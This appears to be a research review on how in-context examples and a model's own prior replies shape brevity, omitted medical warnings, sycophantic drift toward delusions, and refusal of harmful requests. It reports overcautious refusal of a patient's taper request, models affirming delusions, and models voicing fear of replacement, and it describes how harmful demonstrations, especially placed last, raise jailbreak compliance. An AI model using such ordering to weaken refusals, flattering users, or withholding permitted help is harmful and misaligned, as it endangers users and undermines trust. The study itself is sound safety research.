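A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together may also hold a false belief, for example that anything sold without a prescription is harmless. If the examples had the same effect as the instruction, the model would be less likely to correct that belief.

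The effect on accuracy depends on how much the answer is shortened. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested several instructions on school maths problems with five small models. Adding "be concise" shortened the solutions by 11.5% on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. A limit of 100 words shortened them by 32.2% and reduced accuracy by 10.1% relative to the usual prompt. The strictest instruction halved the length and reduced accuracy by 38.7% relative to the same prompt. In maths, the omitted words are often steps that the model needs to reach the answer, so the same loss may not occur when a model already knows a fact and only has to state it.

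Telling a model to be brief sometimes appears to help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that it raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. However, he measured this only on 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because large models did worse on them than small ones. A model that has failed a set of problems with one prompt will tend to do better on them with almost any other, so the selection probably produced part of the gain. Brevity also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, where Hakim thinks the extra words helped connect parts of the passage. When he allowed only a final answer, with no reasoning, accuracy fell for both large and small models.

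In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

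### What the shortening removes

A short answer can keep its important content if the method for shortening it includes a safeguard against stopping too early. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) made models more likely to generate the marker that ends an answer, but added checks that the answer was structurally complete before generation stopped. Quality averaged 8.04 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for the unmodified models and 6.46 for answers cut off at the same length.

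Two medical studies support the same distinction. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system whose answers on a professional version of HealthBench scored an average of 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters and 0.68 when they were between 2,000 and 3,000. The shortest answers tended to leave out required points. The developers then set a target length and listed what the system must never cut, including doses and danger signs. Wu and colleagues prompted models to give complete recommendations within 200 or 500 words. General-purpose models performed better with this prompt than without it, so a length limit can help overall if it comes with a request for completeness.

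Within the usual range of lengths, shorter answers are not reliably less safe. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found almost no correlation between word count and experts' ratings of patient safety (−0.03). But the shortest answer in that study had 227 words, enough for several warnings, so we can infer little from it about one-line replies.

Grading methods can also make short answers look worse than they are. HealthBench awards points for each item an answer includes, which favours long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the hard version of HealthBench, but below both after an adjustment for length. Checking for the one necessary warning would be a better way to measure how brevity affects the medicines answer than counting useful statements.

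### Short examples in place of an instruction

Researchers have hardly tested whether short example answers in a prompt shorten a model's answers to safety questions. The closest evidence comes from maths. Munkhbat and colleagues put eight worked examples before each problem and found that concise examples reliably shortened the solutions of every model they tried. Examples written by people shortened correct solutions more than generating 256 solutions and keeping the shortest correct one did. *GRAD* (2025) also found that short, focused examples led to more concise answers on reasoning tasks, although the examples differed in content as well as length.

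These results make it likely that six one-line answers would shorten the reply about the medicines, but they don't show whether the reply would still include the warning. Munkhbat and colleagues measured the length of correct solutions only, which leaves out any problem the model got wrong because it stopped too soon. They warn that a few fixed examples may keep the model from solving very complex problems, which need more steps, and may add needless steps to very easy ones.

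The effect of an instruction doesn't reliably predict the effect of examples. Munkhbat and colleagues tested two maths-specialised models that hardly shortened their solutions when told to be concise or to stay under 100 words, yet short examples shortened the solutions of every model in the study. On a safety question, the instruction could have the stronger effect. "Answer briefly" clearly applies to every question that follows, whereas six short trivia answers leave open whether a medical question should also get a short answer. An assistant trained to follow instructions might therefore answer the medical question briefly when told to, but at greater length after the examples.

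### From a short answer to a motive

A user who later learns about the kidney warning might conclude that the model was evasive, or that it did not care. The inference needs several premises:

1. The model gave a brief answer to a question about safety.
2. A good answer would have included something that this one left out.
3. The model could have included it.
4. The best explanation for the omission is that the model was hiding something or was indifferent to the user's safety.

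A reader can tell from the answer only that it was brief. Whether it left out something important depends on the medicines, and the correct six-word reply shows that this second premise can be false. A tester can check the third premise, that the model had knowledge of the danger, by asking the same question in a fresh chat or by asking directly about kidney disease. If the model never mentions the danger, a lack of knowledge is enough to explain the omission.

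*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how easily different causes can produce the same kind of omission. Gringras presented matched medical cases as questions from patients and as consultations from doctors, then scored what the answers left out. In one case, a patient had ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus refused in all five answers to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one in all five answers to a psychiatrist, so it evidently could produce the information. Llama 4 omitted a lot in both versions, so Gringras could not tell whether it was withholding information or lacked it. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' versions, and nearly all of these empty answers had reached the limit on output length.

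Even the answers from Opus are poor evidence of indifference. All five told the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. Excessive caution about giving doses to patients would explain these answers better than indifference would. The two versions also differed in wording and some clinical details, and a second judging model found almost no overall gap for Opus between patients and doctors.

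With the quiz prompt, the model may also have answered briefly because it imitated the examples. Blevins and colleagues point out that people adapt their speech partly for social purposes, and that language models lack those psychological goals. They suspect that models match a prompt's style because pre-training on documents, often by a single author, rewards text that stays consistent in style. If the model was imitating the examples, it would keep its answer short whether the question was about medicines or planets.

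Imitation makes a short answer weaker evidence that a model is careless, even if some models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is careless, and that in a fresh chat a careless model answers with a bare "Yes" half the time and a careful one 5% of the time. A bare "Yes" then raises the probability that the model is careless from 10% to about 53%. Now suppose that after six one-line examples, a careless model gives a bare "Yes" 90% of the time and a careful one 80% of the time. The same answer then raises the probability only to about 11%, because both kinds of model usually give it.

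The three explanations also predict different behaviour in other tests. If the model is imitating the examples, longer examples should make the warning reappear, and harmless questions should get equally short answers. An indifferent model would tend to omit warnings in a fresh chat too. An evasive model would leave out particular facts even in long answers, and would probably avoid them when a user asked directly. One brief reply isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for medical assistants, gives its lowest score for conversation to replies "so brief they appear dismissive". That is a reasonable way to judge how a reply comes across to a patient, but the score doesn't show why the reply was short.

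### When a question needs more than the examples show

The examples may explain why the model left out the warning, but they don't make the answer acceptable. A pharmacist who had agreed to answer a quiz in one line per question would drop that format on hearing that someone was about to take two medicines. An assistant that people use for advice should do the same, because the change in stakes is obvious from the question.

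This reply is right about what an assistant should do, and it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that context may change a model's style but not its truthfulness. The recommended behavior also isn't clearly beyond current models, which already adjust their medical answers to the situation. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians asking about the same cases.

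Failing to notice that a question calls for a different kind of answer is not the same as hiding something, so the reply doesn't support the accusation of evasiveness. It does allow "not caring" to be defined as insensitivity to the stakes, which researchers could test without settling whether a model has feelings or motives. They could compare how much the same six examples shorten answers to harmless questions and to dangerous ones. If a model dropped necessary warnings as readily as trivial details, that would be a serious defect in a medical assistant, whatever the cause.

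Telling the model to make exceptions might help but may not be enough. Anthropic's 100-word limit already allowed longer responses when a task required more detail, and the company still found that quality dropped. The quiz examples contain no exceptions, so the model has to infer from the question alone that one is needed.

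## The model's own earlier answers as examples

In an ordinary conversation, the software keeps each question and answer in the context. By the seventh question, the model therefore receives six solved examples, much like a few-shot prompt, though nobody wrote them as demonstrations. If the six answers were brief, confident or agreeable, the seventh may be too. This influence of a model's earlier answers on how it answers later is called self-conditioning.

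If the model had written the six trivia answers itself in the same chat format, they would affect its reply about the medicines exactly as the developer's examples do. But a developer chooses examples once, while each answer the model gives can influence its later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's first answer is brief half the time, and that each later answer has a 70% chance of matching the one before. On average, half of all answers are still brief, as they would be if the answers were independent, but the chance that six in a row are all brief rises from 1.6% to 8.4%. A tester who asked every question in a fresh chat would not see this increase.

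Self-conditioning is different from remembering facts, such as a penicillin allergy that a user mentions in the first message and the model should still take into account in the tenth. It is also different from giving way to pressure from the user's messages. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of such pressure on seven models. When the same false statement came up repeatedly, the models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, which would be surprising if their own previous answers were the main influence. To separate self-conditioning from user pressure, an experimenter has to keep the user's messages the same and change only the assistant's.

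### Inserted replies that contradict an instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how strongly assistant turns work as examples. They told 13 models to answer every question in a particular way, such as always replying "USA". They then inserted between one and 50 assistant turns that did something else, such as replying "EU", and asked a new question. The models had not written these turns, which appeared where their own answers would have been.

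When the instruction called for a fixed word or sentence, the models followed it 27% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, and a model's general ability did not predict its rate. The average rose to 43% when the task required a full answer, for instance in a certain language or tone.

When a model writes full answers instead of fixed words, it has to deal with the question, and its wording varies from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested these differences separately with two further tasks on three models. In one, the models classified each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading it, but they were about as easy to sway as with fixed words. In the other, they wrote a few sentences of facts on an unrelated topic, which requires no attention to the question, yet they resisted the pull of their earlier answers at least as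 well as when they wrote full answers. Varied wording therefore seems to weaken this pull. Induction heads, which copy what followed the same tokens before, would produce this pattern, but Camassa and Shiller did not look inside the models. The six trivia answers are an intermediate case, with different words but the same length.

The content of the instruction mattered a lot for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say something true or friendly, such as "The earth is round", 87% of the time when the inserted turns said the opposite. When the instruction and the inserted turns were swapped, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. Examples seem to have less influence on this model when they conflict with what it learned in training.

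Reasoning before answering also helped. On the full-answer tasks, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 57% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. Hermes-4 70B improved from 4% to 60%, although it sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

In these conversations, the assistant openly disobeyed the user up to 50 times and the user never complained, so a model could reasonably have inferred that the instruction no longer applied. In most real chats, by contrast, the earlier replies don't contradict any instruction, so there may be nothing to keep the model from following them.

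### Removing or summarising earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed assistant turns from 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. A judging model compared each pair of answers on quality and on how well they kept to the topic.

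| What the model received besides the new message | Quality comparable with full history | Keeping to the topic comparable with full history |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 models | 2 of 4 models |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 models | 0 of 4 models |

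Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, so models need some of the information in them. In these tests, however, the replies came from the chatbots that the users originally talked to. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, the users' messages alone often worked about as well as the full history.

Summaries also cut the median answer length by roughly 25%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to less repetition, because models given their full earlier replies tended to go over the same material again. The summaries may also have acted as examples. Each was a single sentence in an assistant turn, so a model that imitated the length of earlier turns would have written less. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Summaries would not help with the quiz prompt either way, since its answers are already one line long.

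Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, where an earlier reply introduces an error or a habit that carries over into a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model's new code kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. A judging model found context pollution in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), and in 59 of 150 conversations.

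In the most common kind, with 39 cases, a model followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, it wrote another version of the code. This looks like self-conditioning, because the model continued with the kind of answer it had given before. In another 27 cases, a model repeated a false claim from an earlier reply, which is closer to recalling wrong information.

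To check whether a long context was enough to cause these errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in the 96 cases from the three most common categories. The pollution disappeared in all 96. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but the perfect score is less impressive because a model can hardly carry over a UMAP setting from unrelated code. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the same history.

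### The same facts with and without the replies

A wrong answer to a maths problem is easier to identify than a polluted answer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) used 48 school maths problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time. In the "dialogue history" condition, the context contained the user's messages and the model's own replies. In the "fresh prefix" condition, it contained only the user's messages. The model had the same facts in both conditions when it gave its final answer.

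| Model | Correct with dialogue history | Correct with fresh prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (68.8%) | 43 of 48 (89.6%) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 46 of 48 (95.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |

The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, but not for Llama-4 Scout. Across all three models, there were 34 cases in which only the fresh prefix led to the correct answer and five in which only the dialogue history did.

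Mistral-7B failed as if it were imitating examples. It had to end every reply with either a final answer or a statement that it needed more information. Asking for more was usually right until the last piece of information arrived, so the conversation history filled up with such requests. At the last turn, Mistral-7B tended to ask again even though it had everything it needed, but it answered when the context did not include its earlier replies.

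This is the clearest parallel to the quiz prompt, because the model kept responding in a way that suited the earlier questions after the situation had changed. Şenol doesn't attribute the whole difference to the content of the replies. Removing them also shortened the context and moved the user's messages closer together. A model may also have built on a wrong guess from an earlier turn, an error that would come more from relying on the guess than from copying the style of its earlier answers.

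Şenol's second experiment used 100-turn dialogues in which the model had to track something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. With the full history, the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. The summary shortened the context, removed the old replies and corrected any mistakes all at once, so this experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to self-conditioning.

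As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated samples of the same reply rose from 0.94 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. A user who took consistency as a sign of reliability would have been misled. The models were fairly weak by current standards, though, and Şenol found that a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on single questions to fit the design. The loss may be smaller in leading assistants.

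### Interviews with and without a history

Self-conditioning can strengthen a pattern only after the model has produced it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) studied where one such pattern came from by interviewing ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as if they were therapy clients. The models often described their training as a difficult childhood and safety tests as betrayal. The researchers counted 11 themes of this kind, such as shame, constraint and fear of replacement. These counts describe the models' text and are not evidence that the models had such feelings.

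The story may have built up during the interview, with each answer supplying material for the next. Khadangi and colleagues tested this in 200 sessions. In half, the model kept the whole conversation in its context, and in the other half, every question began a fresh chat.

The first answer contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions. The two averages should match, because no session has any history before its first answer. They were already well above zero, so the models didn't need a long conversation to start producing these themes.

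With the full history, the number of themes then rose by 0.044 per question, while in the fresh chats it fell by 0.037. The fall probably reflects the order of the questions, since a fresh chat can't be influenced by the one before it. The effect of history is therefore the difference between the two trends, 0.081 themes per question, which would add up to about 0.7 themes by the tenth question. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that history amplifies a pattern that exists without it.

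The history amplified these themes modestly, and the effect varied between models. Over whole sessions, an overall index of the themes in fresh chats was 96.4% of its level with the full history. After unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe, ChatGPT and Grok returned to the themes more strongly if they had the history, while Gemini returned to them strongly in both conditions.

The researchers also tried interrupting the story after the fifth question, with 25 sessions for each method. In one version, the interviewer contradicted the emotional account and replaced it with a technical one, which did not detectably reduce the themes. In another version, the interviewer told the model not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as real memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh. The number of themes then fell by 0.67 per answer, and much of the drop came from Gemini.

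The contradiction mentioned punishment and training, two of the themes it was supposed to remove. Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prompted the model to return to them. Contextual entrainment could have the same effect, since even a denial repeats the words in the context. The result therefore doesn't establish that a correction can't overcome a model's earlier answers.

### Delusional claims in isolation and in conversation

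The drift back after a correction matters more when a user has lost touch with reality. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model responded to simulated users with delusional beliefs. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them in isolation, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they affirmed them.

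Luthra tried several ways of correcting the models during the conversation, such as instructing them at the fourth turn to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, and having them assess their own conduct. Each produced explicit criticism of the user's claims. But once the simulated user returned to the original subject, the models drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

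Luthra favors self-conditioning as the explanation, meaning that the model's earlier affirming replies outweigh one brief correction. Luthra presents this only as a hypothesis and did not test it. The samples were small, and Luthra tried most interventions only on Haiku 5.5.

If the models' earlier answers drew them back to the original claims, we also need to explain why the correction had so little lasting influence. A critical reply becomes an example too, and it is nearer to the next question than the affirming replies are. The affirming replies may have had more influence because there were more of them. But the simulated user was also pressing the original claims again, and that pressure could have brought the models back on its own. Presenting a claim in isolation removes both influences, so it can't show which one mattered. A better test would keep the user's messages the same and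 replace the affirming replies with neutral ones. If the models still drifted back after the correction, self-conditioning would not be the main cause.

Records of real conversations offer some support for Luthra's explanation. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. They fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each message influences later ones and how quickly the influence fades. Users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbots. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted longer and, over time, added up to more than any other influence in the statistical model.

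Mehta and colleagues separate self-conditioning from user pressure better than Luthra's experiments do, but only by statistical estimation, without testing what happens when replies are removed. Anything else that stayed the same throughout a conversation, such as a stored memory about the user, could also make a chatbot's later messages resemble its earlier ones.

Long conversations don't always make a model's answers worse. 404 Media reports on a study of simulated delusional users in which the newest GPT model and Claude were safer and became more cautious as the chats went on, while Grok and Gemini performed worst. Self-conditioning could also contribute to this growing caution, because a model's cautious early answers serve as examples for its later ones. But a longer chat also contains more signs that the user is unwell, and a well-trained model should become more careful for that reason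 alone.

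## Whether examples of compliance make a model comply with harmful requests

The quiz prompt contains no refusals, so a model might learn from it to answer any request, even a dangerous one.

Earlier research had shown that examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can weaken a model's refusals. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested whether harmless examples contribute to this effect. They mixed harmless examples, in which an assistant gives a helpful answer to an ordinary request, with harmful ones, in which it gives a helpful answer to a request that a safety-trained model should refuse.

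### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about how the examples combine. In the table, b is the number of harmless examples in the prompt and h is the number of harmful ones.

| Hypothesis | Compliance depends on | Effect of swapping a harmful example for a harmless one | Effect of adding a harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | b + h | None | Same as adding a harmful one |
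| Harmful count | h alone | Less compliance | None |
| Joint count | b and h, with separate effects | Usually less compliance | More compliance (amplification) or less (dilution) |

The total-count hypothesis would hold if a model learned only that the assistant complies, whatever the request. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, adding an answer to a harmless request should not change the model's behavior, because a safety-trained model already answers such requests. The Bayesian account leads to a similar prediction, because a careful assistant and a reckless one would both answer a harmless question.

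Under the joint-count hypothesis, harmless examples have their own effect on whether the model complies with harmful requests. They might increase compliance by making the model more cooperative in general, or reduce it by strengthening its usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant.

### Swapping harmless examples for harmful ones

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, all in versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Dai and Patel tested them on 1,404 harmful queries from three existing benchmarks. They ran each query with two random selections of examples, which gave 2,808 answers for each mixture. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the chat, and they cut each example to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length.

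A classifier then identified the refusals, and every other answer counted as compliance. The compliance rates therefore include vague or useless answers and may overstate how much dangerous information the models gave. With no examples in the prompt, compliance was 10.3% in GPT-OSS, 15.7% in OLMo, 22.4% in Gemma and 33.8% in Llama.

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share in five steps from none to all. They used a chi-squared test to check whether compliance differed significantly between the five shares. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance differed significantly at all six totals and generally rose with the harmful share. In GPT-OSS, compliance stayed low throughout, although the small differences were significant at four of the six totals.

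Harmful examples therefore had more influence than harmless ones, at least in the first three models. But the harmless examples came from general conversations, so they also differed from the harmful ones in topic and style. Dai and Patel repeated the test with two other sets of harmless examples. One contained requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are safe to answer. The other contained harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, with the same sentence structure and a similar length. The trends were the same, so neither topic nor length seems to explain the difference.

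GPT-OSS is a partial exception, because its compliance with the rewritten requests did not differ significantly at any total. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmless from harmful examples, but the evidence for GPT-OSS is weak because neither kind had much effect on it.

### Adding harmless examples

To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of compliance. If P is the probability that a model complies, then:

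ln(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> ln(h + 1) + β<sub>2</sub> ln(b + 1)

The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> measures the effect of harmless examples. A value near zero fits the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. For Gemma, β<sub>2</sub> was −0.201. Going from 0 to 31 harmless examples raises ln(b + 1) by about 3.47, which changes the log-odds by −0.201 × 3.47, or about −0.70. Since e<sup>−0.70</sup> is about 0.50, the odds of harmful compliance roughly halve.

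Halving the odds roughly halves the probability only when the probability is small. A compliance rate of 50% would fall to 33%, but a rate of 10% would fall to about 5%. The table applies the same calculation to all four models.

| Model | β<sub>2</sub> | Change in the odds from 31 harmless examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% | Dilution |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% | Dilution |
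| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | −4% | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% | Slight amplification |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, the earliest additions matter most. Each doubling of b + 1 multiplies Gemma's odds by 0.87, so the first harmless example lowers them by the same factor as the sixteenth to thirty-first combined. Bigelow and colleagues also found diminishing returns, although their formula uses a power of the number of examples rather than a logarithm.

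These estimates don't apply directly to the quiz prompt, because they all come from prompts with at least eight harmful examples. In a closer case, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often with 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples than with no examples. Since Llama generally complied less as the share of harmful examples fell, a long run of purely harmless examples probably wouldn't have weakened its refusals either. Whether six one-line answers would weaken them is still an open question.

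### Why harmless examples might lower compliance

The harmless examples in the main experiment surprisingly made two models refuse more often, even though most were unrelated to safety and all showed an assistant complying. Dai and Patel suggest that these models inferred from the ordinary exchanges that the assistant was "helpful and harmless", and that this reinforced their tendency to refuse.

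The Bayesian account can explain this if the requests count as evidence as well as the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of requests are harmless in ordinary conversations, but only half are in conversations where someone is exploiting a reckless assistant. Each harmless request then roughly doubles the odds that the conversation is ordinary, even if both assistants would have answered it. But this argument applies to any model, so it doesn't explain why OLMo showed no dilution.

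The harmful examples did not lose influence by being further from the query. The researchers put the harmless examples first, so the harmful ones stayed next to the query however many harmless ones they added. The longer context might have had an effect of its own, though. Researchers could check this by replacing the harmless examples with unrelated prose of the same length. If compliance fell just as much, the examples' helpful answers would not be the cause.

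### What changed during OLMo's training

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless examples changed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

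After supervised fine-tuning, β<sub>2</sub> was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. It was −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, and neither value differed significantly from zero. It seems that general cooperativeness could weaken the refusals the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, but this effect was no longer detectable after DPO.

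Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the "critical" stage in their abstract, but in their discussion they say more cautiously that it coincided with the change. The caution is justified because the training data changed along with the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' paper, reports that safety prompts made up about 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning and 10% in DPO. The DPO stage also added 10,000 prompts for artificial multi-turn conversations, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed only in the last turn. Some of the earlier turns were separate questions on related subjects, much like harmless examples before a query. Training on such conversations might have taught the model to judge the last request separately from the earlier turns. Repeating DPO without them would show whether they contributed to the change.

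Although β<sub>2</sub> changed, OLMo scored worse on other safety tests after DPO. On the developers' tests, the 32-billion-weight model's safety score fell from 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 88.9 after DPO, and was 89.5 in the final model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-weight versions without demonstrations and found that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers. On one benchmark, this share was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the final model. Such scores alone would not have shown that the model had become less sensitive to harmless examples.

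*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the log-probability of a harmful answer changed as harmful examples accumulated, at several points during training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made a harmful answer less likely before examples accumulated, but neither slowed the model's learning from further examples. This is consistent with the results for OLMo, where DPO removed the influence of harmless examples but a large number of harmful ones could still raise compliance. The models tested in that paper are now old, and at least one newer model, GPT-OSS, can resist 128 harmful examples fairly well.

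### The influence of recent examples

Dai and Patel also changed the order of 64 examples, half of them harmful. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Mixing the two kinds throughout the prompt gave results in between. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, order changed compliance by only one or two points.

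Placing the harmful examples first or in the middle gave almost the same result, although their distances from the query were quite different. In both cases, a block of harmless examples separated them from the query. The most recent examples therefore seem to have had much more influence than the rest, a pattern called recency bias.

In the main experiment, the harmless examples always came first, where they probably had the least influence, so the dilution in Gemma and Llama might have been stronger if they had come last. Even OLMo, which showed no significant dilution, complied less when the harmless examples were nearest to the query. The experiment can't show whether this was because of the harmless examples themselves or because the harmful ones were further away.

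A Bayesian calculation that discounts older evidence would produce recency bias, and the results of Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiments fitted such a calculation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a much simpler task, in which base models with 3 to 4 billion weights learned made-up labels for sentences from up to 12 examples. In one of the models, about two dozen attention heads worked against whichever label had appeared most recently, and switching them off made the model biased towards that label.

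If something similar happens in chat models, recency bias would depend on the balance between attention heads that favour recent examples and heads that counteract this preference, which could explain why the bias varies so much between models. But a refusal is much more complicated than a one-word label, and nobody seems to have looked for such heads in a model reading examples of compliance.

Later examples also don't always have the most influence. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT favoured the labels that came first in a list. Even in Gemma, placing harmful examples last no longer had an advantage over mixing the two kinds when harmful examples made up three quarters of the prompt. This is probably because mixing them then also put several harmful examples near the query.

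Recency bias suggests that a model's latest few answers in a conversation influence its next one more than its earlier answers do. This makes Luthra's results harder to explain by self-conditioning alone, since the critical replies came after the affirming ones.

### Copied phrases in refusals

Dai and Patel also tested whether a model that picks up the format of the examples picks up their compliance too. Half of the 64 examples were harmful. They began every example answer with the same phrase, which was either neutral or expressed willingness to help, and counted how often the models began their own answers with it.

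Llama copied the neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals and the willing phrase in 51.5%, so it could begin an answer exactly as the examples did and still refuse. In the clearest case, with prompts containing 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples, Llama copied the neutral phrase in most of its answers but complied less often than it did without examples. Llama seems to pick up the format of the examples largely separately from their compliance.

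Gemma, by contrast, copied the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals. It almost never copied the neutral phrase when refusing either. OLMo was in between, copying the phrases in some of its refusals but more often when it complied. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal that ignored the format.

Dai and Patel interpret this as two kinds of refusal. In Llama, whether to refuse and how to format the answer are separate decisions, so the examples can control one without the other. In Gemma, refusal overrides the examples, so they no longer affect how the model writes once it is going to refuse.

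The second interpretation goes somewhat further than the evidence. Safety training may have taught Gemma to begin nearly every refusal with the same few words, which would prevent it from opening with a phrase copied from the examples. Gemma might still imitate the examples' length or tone later in the refusal. Measuring those features would show whether refusal blocks all influence from the examples or only stops Gemma from copying their opening words.

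Another explanation is that writing a willing opening phrase might make a model more likely to comply, rather than the other way round, since the model generates the phrase before the rest of the answer. This is probably not the main explanation for Gemma, because adding the phrase to the examples lowered its compliance by 19 to 23 percentage points instead of raising it. In Llama and OLMo, adding the phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points. An opening that signals willingness can therefore affect what follows, so format and compliance are not fully independent even in Llama.

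A developer therefore can't judge a model's refusals by how closely it follows the examples' format. Llama might answer every question in the quiz format and still refuse a dangerous request in that format, whereas Gemma would almost certainly be complying if it answered such a request with the examples' opening phrase.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Examples of compliance might stop a model from representing a harmful request as harmful, or they might make it answer a request it still represents as harmful. The model's behaviour alone can't show which happened, but studies of models' internal activity suggest that these are different processes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of Llama and Qwen models at two points in the prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the request, the states clustered by whether the request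 was harmful, even when the model then complied. At the last token before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then used activation steering to change these states. Shifting the activations for a harmless request in the "harmful" direction made the models answer that the request could cause harm. Shifting them in the "refusal" direction made the models refuse, but when asked, they generally still answered that the request was harmless. Some techniques for weakening refusals reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

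Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 versions of eight chat models after such fine-tuning. In every version, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's state at the end of the request. Just before the answer, however, the states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, with the largest shifts in the models whose compliance had risen most.

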